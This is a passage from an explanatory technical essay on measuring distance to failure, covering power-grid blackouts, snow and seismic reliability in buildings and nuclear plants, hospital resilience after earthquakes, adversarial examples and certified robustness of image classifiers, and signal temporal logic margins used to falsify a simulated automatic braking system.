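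The list also leaves out combinations. If every node and line of the Great Britain model counts as a component, there are 285 single failures but 40,470 pairs. One alternative is to keep removing components until the grid fails and use the number removed as the distance to failure. Galindo-González, Angulo-Garcia and Osorio did this with a model of the Colombian grid in *Decreased resilience in power grids under dynamically induced vulnerabilities* (2020). Removing the most heavily loaded lines first led to a total blackout sooner than any other order they tried, including a random one.

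The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had many interacting causes, according to the official inquiry published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. They included oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generators disconnecting. A test that removes one component at a time does not cover such a combination. A basin stability estimate from the swing equation would not have covered it either, because that equation does not represent voltage problems.

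Researchers can now simulate far more events, with better models. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Joule* that examined billions of possible trigger events on the European grid, in scenarios ranging from today's carbon emissions to zero. The risk of blackouts could rise as emissions fall, but spending an extra 1.1 to 2.5 billion euros a year on stability and transmission lines could reduce it. This would increase Europe's current spending on its electricity system by about 2%.

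## Buildings and reactors: distance to failure under earthquakes, and time to repair

Structural engineers can't test a finished reactor by shaking it until it breaks, and the strongest earthquake a building will experience may exceed any on record at its site. They therefore calculate the distance to failure from what they know about loads and materials, and include their uncertainty in the result. For hospitals and other essential services, they also measure how much service is lost between the earthquake and the end of repairs.

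### The safety factor and the reliability index

The simplest margin in engineering is the safety factor, which is strength divided by load. A roof that can carry 200 tonnes and has to carry 120 has a safety factor of 1.67. Neither number is exact, however. Beams of the same type vary in strength, and the heaviest snow varies from winter to winter. Engineers therefore treat strength and load as random quantities and calculate the reliability index:

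β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The table compares two roofs, each with a mean strength of 200 tonnes and a mean load of 120 tonnes, so both have a safety factor of 1.67.

| Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Square root of the summed variances | β | Probability of failure |
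|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 25 | 3.2 | 0.0007 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 1.6 | 0.055 |

The second roof is about eighty times as likely to fail, and the safety factor gives no hint of it.

A roof fails when the load exceeds the strength, so only the difference between them matters. If both are normally distributed and independent, the difference is also normally distributed. β measures the distance from the mean difference to zero, where the roof fails, in standard deviations instead of tonnes. The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation shows that the first roof is most likely to fail when its strength is lower than expected and the load is higher, both at about 149 tonnes, so neither value has to be extreme on its own.

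The probability of failure for a given β depends on the assumed distributions. Yearly maximum loads often have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution, and a Gumbel distribution is a common choice for modeling them. If the load on the first roof follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, β is still 3.2, but the probability of failure is about 0.0025, almost four times the value under a normal distribution. The difference comes from rare loads, about which engineers have the least data.

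### Targets in building codes

ASCE 7-22, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings, sets a target reliability index β of 3.0 for failures in ordinary buildings where the material yields before it breaks. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) gives the equivalent annual probability of failure as 3 in 100,000. The two figures roughly agree if β refers to a 50-year period, since Φ(−3) is about 0.0013 and the annual rate over 50 years gives 0.0015.

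No owner could check such a figure on a single building, but the failure rate could be noticeable across a country. Maguire and colleagues suggest considering the roughly 10,000 communities in the United States. If the figure is right, no more than about one of them every three years should see failures from too much snow.

The previous method for snow loads used a fixed safety factor, which gave some places more margin than they needed and others too little. Engineers took the snow load that a place reaches once in 50 years on average and multiplied it by 1.6. The factor dates from 1980 and was based on the average behaviour of snow at eight locations. In Minneapolis, where snow is heavy every year, the extreme load is not far above the usual one, so 1.6 was more than enough. In Baltimore, snow usually melts between storms, but a few large storms in a cold spell can leave as much on the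 ground as Minneapolis has ever recorded, so 1.6 was too small.

Maguire and colleagues describe how the new snow-load maps were made. They fitted a distribution to the snow records from each of nearly 8,000 sites. They then simulated random snow loads on a steel roof beam of random strength to find the design load at which the beam just met the reliability target. In Baltimore, the design load on the ground rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 times 1.6) to 60, which added about 1% to the total cost of two metal buildings there. Baltimore County had already noticed the problem and required stronger roofs than the national standard did. In most places the design load changed little, and the average roof load rose by 5%.

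The new loads still depend on extrapolation, because the target is one failure in 30,000 years and the snow records cover well under 150 years, many of them less than 50. The simulation also covers only variation in snow and steel, so it leaves out construction errors, such as missing bolts.

The target for earthquakes is looser. According to the structural software company ideCAD, the 2016 edition of the standard adjusts design values in most of the country so that a typical structure has a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. That is about 2 in 10,000 a year, almost seven times the figure for snow, even though the earthquake figure is for a collapse and the snow figure is for a beam yielding. Showalter and Hyde attribute the difference to the standard's aim for earthquakes, which is to prevent collapse in the strongest shaking it considers. In that shaking, the standard allows an ordinary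 building a 10% chance of total or partial collapse. The limit for hospitals and other essential buildings is 2.5%, and engineers multiply the design forces by 1.5 to meet it.

### The seismic margin of a nuclear plant

To calculate the yearly chance of collapse, engineers need to know how often strong shaking occurs at the site. A company seeking approval for a standard reactor design may not have a site yet. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore accepts a measure that describes the plant alone. The seismic margin of a component is the strength of shaking at which engineers have 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 5%. The NRC gives the formula in *Interim Staff Guidance on Implementation of a Probabilistic Risk Assessment-Based Seismic Margin Analysis* (2010):

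seismic margin = A_m × exp[−1.65(β_R + β_U)]

A_m is the best estimate of the shaking at which the component is as likely to fail as not. Engineers usually state it as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. β_R and β_U are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, not reliability indices. β_R measures random variation, since two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can do different damage. β_U measures the engineers' uncertainty about A_m.

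Suppose a cooling pump has A_m = 1.5 g, β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.65 standard deviations below its mean. The first step uses this to allow for ignorance:

1.5 × exp(−1.65 × 0.35) = 0.84 g

The engineers are 95% confident that the true midpoint is at least 0.84 g. The second step allows for chance:

0.84 × exp(−1.65 × 0.25) = 0.56 g

If the midpoint really is 0.84 g, the pump fails in 5% of earthquakes that reach 0.56 g. This is the pump's seismic margin.

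The regulator divides the margin by the design earthquake, the shaking for which the designers must show that the plant can shut down safely. The ratio must be at least 1.67 for the plant as a whole, so a design earthquake of 0.3 g requires a margin of at least 0.5 g. The pump meets this requirement with a ratio of 1.86. Its plain safety factor would have been 5 (1.5 g divided by 0.3 g).

A second pump has a higher A_m of 1.8 g, but if nobody has tested this model and β_U is 0.60, its margin is only 0.44 g, which falls short. If tests then confirm the estimate of 1.8 g and reduce β_U to 0.35, the margin rises to 0.67 g, although the pump is the same. The seismic margin therefore depends on how much is known about the pump as well as how strong it is, which gives a company a reason to pay for tests.

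NRC staff also accept a shorter calculation that merges the two kinds of uncertainty into one, β_C, the square root of β_R² + β_U². The margin is then the shaking at which the component has a 1% chance of failure:

seismic margin ≈ A_m × exp(−2.33β_C)

For the first pump β_C is 0.43 and the margin 0.55 g, almost the same as before. The merged figure also gives the chance of failure at any other level of shaking, which engineers call the fragility:

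| Peak ground acceleration | Chance that the first pump fails |
|---|---|
| 0.3 g | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.5 g | 0.5% |
| 1.0 g | 17% |
| 1.5 g | 50% |

The guidance allows a simple rule for combining the margins of a plant's thousands of components. If the failure of any one part disables a system, the system has the margin of its weakest part. For example, a cooling system whose pump has a margin of 0.56 g and whose power supply has a margin of 0.70 g has a margin of 0.56 g. An accident sequence that requires several systems to fail together has the margin of the strongest system. If a backup system with a margin of 0.80 g must also fail before the reactor core is damaged, that sequence has a margin of 0.80 g. The plant's margin is the lowest among all the sequences that lead to core damage or a breach of the containment.

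The weakest-part rule slightly overstates the margin of safety. If two independent parts each have a 1% chance of failure at some level of shaking, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 2%, but the rule leaves out the second part. With dozens of equally weak parts, the error could be serious.

Requiring a ratio of 1.67 turns the margin back into a pass-fail verdict, but the applicant also has to list the margins and the ways each part can fail, so a reviewer can see where the plant is weakest. The analysis continues after the design is approved. Once a company chooses a site, it has to add local dangers such as soil that liquefies or slopes that slip. Before anyone loads fuel, the owner has to confirm the margin for the plant as built.

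In July, the US NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, including rules on where companies may build. An NRC draft guide sorts sites into five categories by how much radioactive material a plant could release if nothing held it back, and links these to seismic design categories. Building codes similarly set stricter requirements for hospitals than for warehouses.

### Loss of service and the time to repair

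A hospital can remain standing after an earthquake and still be unable to treat patients. Researchers surveyed 118 healthcare facilities after the April 2016 earthquakes in Kumamoto, Japan, and estimated that the stricken areas had lost about 15% of their healthcare capacity. PreventionWeb's *Post-earthquake hospital functionality evaluation* lists damage to buildings, critical systems and medical equipment as the main reasons for evacuations. A reliability index for the building's frame covers only part of this damage and does not include repair time.

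In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure that combines the size of the loss with its duration. Let Q(t) be the service at time t as a percentage of normal, t₀ the time of the earthquake and t₁ the time at which service is back to normal. Then

loss of resilience = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

On a graph, this loss is the area between full service and actual service over time. If a hospital loses 40% of its service and recovers in a straight line over 50 days, the area is a triangle of ½ × 40 × 50 = 1,000 percent-days. A hospital that loses 20% and recovers in a straight line over 100 days has the same total, ½ × 20 × 100 = 1,000. Either loss is equivalent to closing completely for ten days.

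Patients might not regard the two hospitals as equal. Suppose the town needs at least 70% of normal service to treat urgent cases. The first hospital is below that level for twelve and a half days, probably when most of the injured arrive, while the second never falls below it. The integral is useful for adding up a loss, but it can't replace a failure boundary because it doesn't show whether service fell below the level needed.

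In *Seismic resilience of a hospital system*, Cimellaro, Reinhorn and Bruneau (2010) applied the idea to six hospital buildings in Memphis, Tennessee. They combined standard fragility curves for each type of building with four levels of earthquake, from one with a 20% chance of being exceeded in 50 years to one with a 2% chance. They compared four options: leaving the buildings alone, strengthening them enough to protect lives, strengthening them enough to stay in use right after an earthquake, and rebuilding. Their resilience score is the area under the service curve as a percentage of full service, so higher is better.

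| Option | Cost of the work, million dollars | Expected earthquake losses over 30 years, million dollars | Recovery time, days | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 32.3 | 65 | 65.0% |
| Protect lives | 32.8 | 18.8 | 38 | 87.1% |
| Stay in use | 66.4 | 9.5 | 10 | 96.8% |
| Rebuild | 92.3 | 5.8 | 6 | 98.7% |

The first $33 million of work raises resilience by 22 points, the next $34 million by about 10, and the last $26 million by only 2. Doing nothing has the lowest total cost, at $32 million for the work and expected losses combined, compared with $52 million for protecting lives. A city would pay for the stronger buildings to keep its hospitals open after an earthquake, and the last two columns show what it would get.

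The results are given to more decimal places than the model justifies. Recovery times come from a fixed table, which assigns 68 days to moderate damage of the most common building type and 270 to extensive damage. One hospital is built of unreinforced brick or block, but its strengthened versions are modelled with the curves for a concrete building because suitable ones were lacking. The expected losses include an assumed $100,000 a day for each 929 square metres out of use, to account for deaths from lack of treatment. The model also leaves out damage to the roads patients would use.

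A resilience percentage also depends on the averaging period. A loss of 1,000 percent-days gives a resilience of 90% over 100 days, 97.3% over a year and 99.9% over 30 years. Cimellaro and colleagues use 30 years for the costs, but they must have averaged resilience over a much shorter period, because a 65-day outage could not bring a 30-year average down to 65%. The four options would rank in the same order over either period.

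For a water network, service can be measured in litres delivered. For hospitals, Cimellaro and colleagues propose measuring how long patients wait for treatment, compared with the normal wait and with the wait when the hospital is working at full capacity. Their separate model for waiting times includes beds, operating rooms and the number of operations a day, though the Memphis figures come from the simpler calculation. For a whole city, they suggest counting the people still waiting for help. The same earthquake could look mild on one of these scales and severe on another, so hospitals and authorities have to agree on the scale before they compare scores.

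### When the design earthquake is too low

All these calculations rely on well-understood physics. Engineers can compute how far a beam bends under a given force, and they can bolt a pump to a shaking table and increase the motion. They also have measurements of real materials and records of how similar structures fared in past earthquakes. The EU code of practice requires a safety margin from AI developers, but they have no comparable theory of how a model fails.

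The least reliable part of a safety margin is usually the estimate of the load. A seismic margin in g is a property of the plant, but its ratio to the design earthquake is only as accurate as the estimate of ground motion. Basin stability also depends on an assumed range of disturbances. Suppose geologists revise the design earthquake in the pump example from 0.3 g to 0.5 g. The pump's margin is still 0.56 g, but the ratio falls from 1.86 to 1.11, below the required 1.67. Its chance of failure in the design earthquake rises from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 200.

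After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the owners of US nuclear plants re-estimated the earthquake ground motion at their sites, using data and methods from the previous 30 to 40 years that the original designers did not have. According to an NRC record of the review, they then compared the new estimates with each plant's original design earthquake to determine which plants needed a new risk evaluation. A plant that had met its requirement for decades could therefore need a new evaluation even if the plant itself had not changed.

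An earthquake can exceed the design level even when that level was chosen correctly. Early risk studies of plants in the eastern United States found that most of the earthquake-related risk of a core melt came from shaking of about two to four times the design level. A margin of 1.67 falls below that range, and how well a plant that just meets it would perform there depends on how steeply its chance of failure rises with stronger shaking. To calculate the risk, engineers have to multiply the chance of failure at each level of shaking by how often that level occurs at the site, and add up the results. The NRC does not accept the seismic margin as a permanent substitute for this calculation. In *NRC Staff response to Question* (2023), Lauron told the reactor developer Holtec that a margin analysis is acceptable for a construction permit, but that the staff expect a full seismic risk analysis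 in support of the operating licence.

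## Image classifiers: the smallest change that causes an error

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "panda". Unlike a reactor, a classifier is easy to test until it fails, because anyone with a copy can alter a picture until the label changes, which takes some computing time. Researchers have therefore estimated distances to failure for classifiers on thousands of pictures, but many of the estimates they published up to 2018 were far too large.

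### Adversarial examples

A classifier receives a colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. It calculates a score for every possible label and picks the label with the highest. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for small changes to these numbers that would alter the label. They got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label a series of ordinary pictures "ostrich". The changes were too small to see, averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps of brightness on a screen. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

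The distance to failure for a picture x is the size of the smallest change r that alters the label:

distance(x) = min ‖r‖ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

The norm ‖r‖ measures the size of a change, and two norms are common. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 distance of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any number, so an L∞ distance of 8/255 lets every number change by up to 8 steps at once.

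A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to the size of the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues compared six classifiers of handwritten digits. The least accurate misclassified 20% of unaltered digits, yet it took the largest changes to cause errors in it, 0.14 per pixel on average. The two most accurate misclassified about 1.6%, and changes of only about 0.06 were enough.

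Most later work reports robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and whose distance to failure exceeds a fixed value. This is a pass-fail result at one distance, so it shows how the margin is distributed only if researchers measure it at several distances.

### Upper and lower limits on the distance

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how much slightly increasing each number in the picture would raise the score of a wrong label. The attacker changes all the numbers a little in the most harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while keeping the total change within a set size. If a change of size 0.5 alters the label, the distance is at most 0.5, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on the altered picture. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit on the distance,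 because a better search might succeed. The search for minimal fatal shocks in power grids also gives only an upper limit.

A lower limit requires a proof that no change below that size alters the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that deciding this exactly is NP-complete for common types of network, and that the known exact methods take too long on large ones. Researchers therefore accept a proven limit that may understate the smallest change that alters the label. They call this limit a certified radius.

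One way to get a certified radius is to limit how fast the scores can change. If L is the limit (the Lipschitz constant) and distances are in the L2 norm, then

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

A big lead in the scores means little if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 on a picture, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34.

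A classifier can also have a certified radius around a picture it labels wrongly. If it labels a panda "gibbon", the proof shows only that it will give the same label to every picture within that radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Limiting L requires a specially built network, but the method of Cohen and colleagues works with any network, however large. It makes many copies of the picture and adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It then runs the network on the copies and returns the most frequent label. The proof applies to the classifier formed by this vote, not to the original network.

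Suppose the network gives the label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker then shifts x by δ. The noisy copies shift with it, but the old and new clouds of copies overlap, so A cannot lose all its votes at once. How many it loses depends on where the network's boundary lies. Cohen and colleagues prove that, of all networks with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For A to have won the share p_A at x, this boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The shift brings x closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and A's share falls to

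Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With two labels, A keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, that is, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The reliability index β for buildings is a similar quantity, a distance to failure in standard deviations. With more labels, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is now the least share that A can have and p_B the greatest share that any other label can have. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

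R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16

In the worst case, a shift of 0.5 reduces A's share from 99% to 91%, a shift of 1.0 reduces it to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 reduces it to about 50%, so A no longer has a majority. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two shares alone.

The shares come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, so no picture in that test can have a certified radius above 0.80.

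Adding more noise raises the maximum radius that can be certified but also obscures the photo. On ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories, a classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered photos correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, only 44% of unaltered photos were labelled correctly, but 12% were certified at a radius of 3.0. Certifying a single photo took 110 seconds.

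### How published margins collapsed

Before smoothing, most defences came with no proof. Researchers attacked their own classifier, the attack mostly failed, and they published the share of pictures it still classified correctly. In effect, they treated a failed search as a lower limit on the size of the smallest change that causes an error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine such defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. The papers claimed these defences held even against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier except its random choices. Seven of the nine deprived the attacker of a useful gradient, which stopped the usual search from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using changes no larger than the original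 papers allowed.

One defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. In its designers' strongest test, it still classified 32.8% of the pictures correctly. The designers had dismissed an attack covering a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random versions of each picture, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a second network to clean up each picture before classifying it. This involved a chain of calculations too long to give a usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues substituted a simple approximation, and accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

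A third defence replaced each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones, and its designers reported 80% accuracy against attackers with full knowledge. Their own results suggested this figure was too high, because adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full knowledge could have used those too. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

Both defences that held up used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. The better one kept 47% accuracy when every number in the picture could change by up to about 8 steps. This paper and two earlier ones showed that 18 defences were weaker than reported, according to a count by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

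### Tested and certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Testing is now much more uniform. RobustBench, a public ranking, runs the same four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every classifier. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in its main category, which uses small photos from the CIFAR-10 collection and an L∞ distance of 8/255. According to Brau and colleagues, the best tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%. Training that model took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that reaching the likely ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

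These figures are still upper limits, and they fall when the attack improves. One ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) had 48.4% accuracy under a single strong attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieved the best certified results from limiting L. They trained networks with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their results with one of the better tested models.

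| Pictures | Evidence | Permitted change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Proof (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Proof (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Proof (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Proof (Hu and colleagues) | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack | L∞, 4/255 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

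Rows with different norms cannot be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, an L2 distance of 108/255 allows all 3,072 numbers to change by just under 2 steps each (108/√3,072), while the usual attack may change them all by 8 steps. So the proofs cover much smaller changes than the tests do, and fewer pictures pass.

Smoothing does better at large distances. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% of ImageNet photos at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22.4% for Hu and colleagues. But Cohen's proof holds with 99.9% confidence and needs 100,000 runs of the network per photo, while Hu's method needs one run and no sampling. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, about two points more than the best earlier method in its comparison.

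For a given classifier, norm and distance, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both for each model, which is good practice because the gap shows how much remains unknown. If a proof covers 50% of pictures and attacks cause errors on another 30%, the remaining 20% may or may not be robust.

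The lower limit is reliable only if the program that calculates it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in one widely cited certification program. The program had certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that distance. Another source of error is a common shortcut for calculating L, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

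### Random and chosen changes in many dimensions

A classifier can work well on grainy photos even if a tiny change, chosen to cause an error, would make it fail. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. The same kind of classifier got none right after changes that were chosen to cause errors and were about a sixteenth as large.

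The explanation is mostly geometry. Suppose a picture consists of 10,000 numbers and the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1. A push of length 1 straight at the boundary reaches it, and anything longer crosses it. A random push spreads its length over all 10,000 dimensions. The part of it that points at the boundary is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

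length / √10,000

For a random push of length 30, the part directed toward the decision boundary has a standard deviation of 0.3. The push crosses the boundary only if that part exceeds 1, or 3.33 standard deviations, which happens about once in 2,300 tries.

| Length of random push | Standard deviation towards the boundary | Pushes that cross |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1 in 2,300 |
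| 50 | 0.5 | 1 in 44 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1 in 6 |

A tester who tried a thousand random pushes of length 30 would probably see no failure and estimate a basin size of 100%, even though an attacker could cause a failure with a push of length 1.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest change that causes an error, where d is the number of dimensions. They also consider an attacker who can combine only m randomly selected directions and needs a change about √(d/m) times the minimum. With 100 directions out of 10,000, this attacker needs about ten times the minimum, compared with about 100 times for random noise.

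For real networks, flatness is a fair approximation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it to estimate the distance from the error rate in noise:

distance ≈ −σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

An error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 gives a predicted distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. For most of the pictures tested, the nearest error that an attack could find was about as far away as predicted.

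One picture of a panda shows how the estimate can fail. The network labelled 0.1% of the picture's noisy copies "miniature poodle" when the noise had a length of about 31, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack found a poodle error at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

### Does pixel distance matter outside the laboratory?

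Gilmer and colleagues object that few people who want to fool a classifier need to keep the change small. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the video or film it off a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and wind sometimes knocks signs down too. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing case.

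Pixel distance is also a bad measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone sees a difference when a photo shifts sideways by one pixel, but the distance is large in any of the usual norms. One altered photo can look almost perfect while another at the same L2 distance from the original looks badly damaged.

A model's margin against one type of change may also be a poor guide to its margin against another. *MultiRobustBench*, which *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When each model had to withstand the worst of these attacks, accuracy was lower than random guessing would give.

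Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers more accurate on images with random noise, and that training with noise increased the distance to the nearest error. Defences that only hid the gradient did not improve accuracy in noise to the same extent, so testing with noise can help expose them. These results link pixel distance to one disturbance that occurs in real camera images, but not to changes such as a cropped video or a bag over a sign.

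A second reply is that the method does not depend on pixels. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof based on L works with any distance for which one can calculate L. Researchers have already used it to certify text classifiers against a set number of edits, although the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. For a car's camera, the distance could be degrees of rotation or the density of fog.

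The objection therefore rules out treating a pixel margin as a measure of general safety, but the distinction between upper and lower limits still holds. It also raises a problem that no choice of unit can solve, because a car still has to cross a junction safely when the stop sign has been knocked over and isn't in the picture.

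## Automatic braking and robots: margins measured along a course of action

A classifier labels one picture at a time, but a car makes a long series of decisions, and one mistake may or may not cause a crash. A margin for driving therefore has to cover the whole course of events. Engineers who test cars and robots in simulation calculate such margins from a written requirement and a moment-by-moment record of what the machine did.

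### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Its basic parts are comparisons such as "the gap is more than 2 metres". Engineers combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and with time words such as "always" and "eventually", which can have a time limit.

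An STL requirement has two readings. One is a plain verdict, true or false. The other is a signed number, usually called robustness. A positive number means that the run met the requirement, a negative number means that it did not, and the size is the margin. The rules are short:

margin(gap > 2) = gap − 2, at each moment

margin(not A) = −margin(A)

margin(A and B) = the smaller of margin(A) and margin(B)

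margin(A or B) = the larger of margin(A) and margin(B)

margin(always A) = the smallest margin(A) at any moment in the period

margin(eventually A) = the largest margin(A) at any moment in the period

"And" takes the smaller of its two parts' margins because both parts have to hold, as in the weakest-part rule for reactors. "Always" works like "and" applied across every moment.

Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres behind the car in front. In one run, the gaps at four moments are 12, 6, 2.5 and 4 metres. Subtracting 2 from each gives 10, 4, 0.5 and 2, and the margin is the smallest of these, 0.5 metres. In another run, the gaps are 20, 14, 9 and 11 metres, so the margin is 7 metres. Both runs pass. If the smallest gap in either run had been 1.5 metres, the margin would have been −0.5 metres and that run would have failed.

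A margin of 0.5 means that the run would still pass if every gap were shortened by any amount less than half a metre. This measures how close the recorded run came to failing, but it doesn't show how much wetter the road could be, or how much later the camera could detect an obstacle, before the gap shrank by half a metre. The margin also ignores duration, so a car that came within 2.5 metres once gets the same 0.5 as a car that stayed at that distance for an hour. Other versions measure time, such as how long before a deadline a required event occurs.

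*Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (Candussio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed margin to compare requirements with each other. Two requirements count as similar if they give similar margins on the same runs, even if they are written differently.

### Searching for a crash in an automatic braking system

Margins are most useful to testers as a guide to where failures are. Suppose a car must stay below 120 kilometres an hour for 30 seconds. A run with a top speed of 80 and one with a top speed of 119 both pass, but their margins are 40 and 1, which gives a tester reason to look more closely at the second. A search program tries an input, such as a pattern of throttle and braking, records the margin, and uses the results so far to pick an input that should give a smaller one. It stops when the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out. The program needs only the system's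 inputs and outputs, so it also works on systems whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) applied this to a simulated automatic braking system. Radar measured the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier to detect a car ahead. The distance to a stationary car had to stay above zero. The simulation could start at any speed up to 40 miles an hour and any distance up to 60 metres, and the camera could in principle deliver any of about 10^4,300,000 pictures.

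No search can cover that many pictures, so Dreossi and colleagues first left them out. They simulated the car once with a perfect classifier and once with one that was always wrong. Some combinations of speed and distance were safe with the perfect classifier but not with the other. A mistake by the classifier could cause a crash only in this "region of uncertainty." The researchers used the true-or-false reading of the requirement to map this region and the signed reading for the search itself.

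They then generated road pictures that varied in the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, the network that earlier researchers had caused to mislabel images as ostriches, often missed a car in the middle of the road but recognised one in either lane. Dreossi and colleagues then ran the full simulation with such pictures, using speeds and distances from the region of uncertainty.

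| Speed, miles per hour | Starting distance, metres | Position of the other car | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Middle | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | Left | 12.41 |

At three other combinations, the car stopped with 7.40 to 9.93 metres to spare although the classifier had missed the obstacle. A mistake by a newer network, Inception-v3, also had no effect, because the other car was less than 5 metres away and the system was already relying on radar. A classifier's error rate, or its margin in pixels, is therefore weak evidence of a car's safety without a simulation of how the car responds to the classifier's output.

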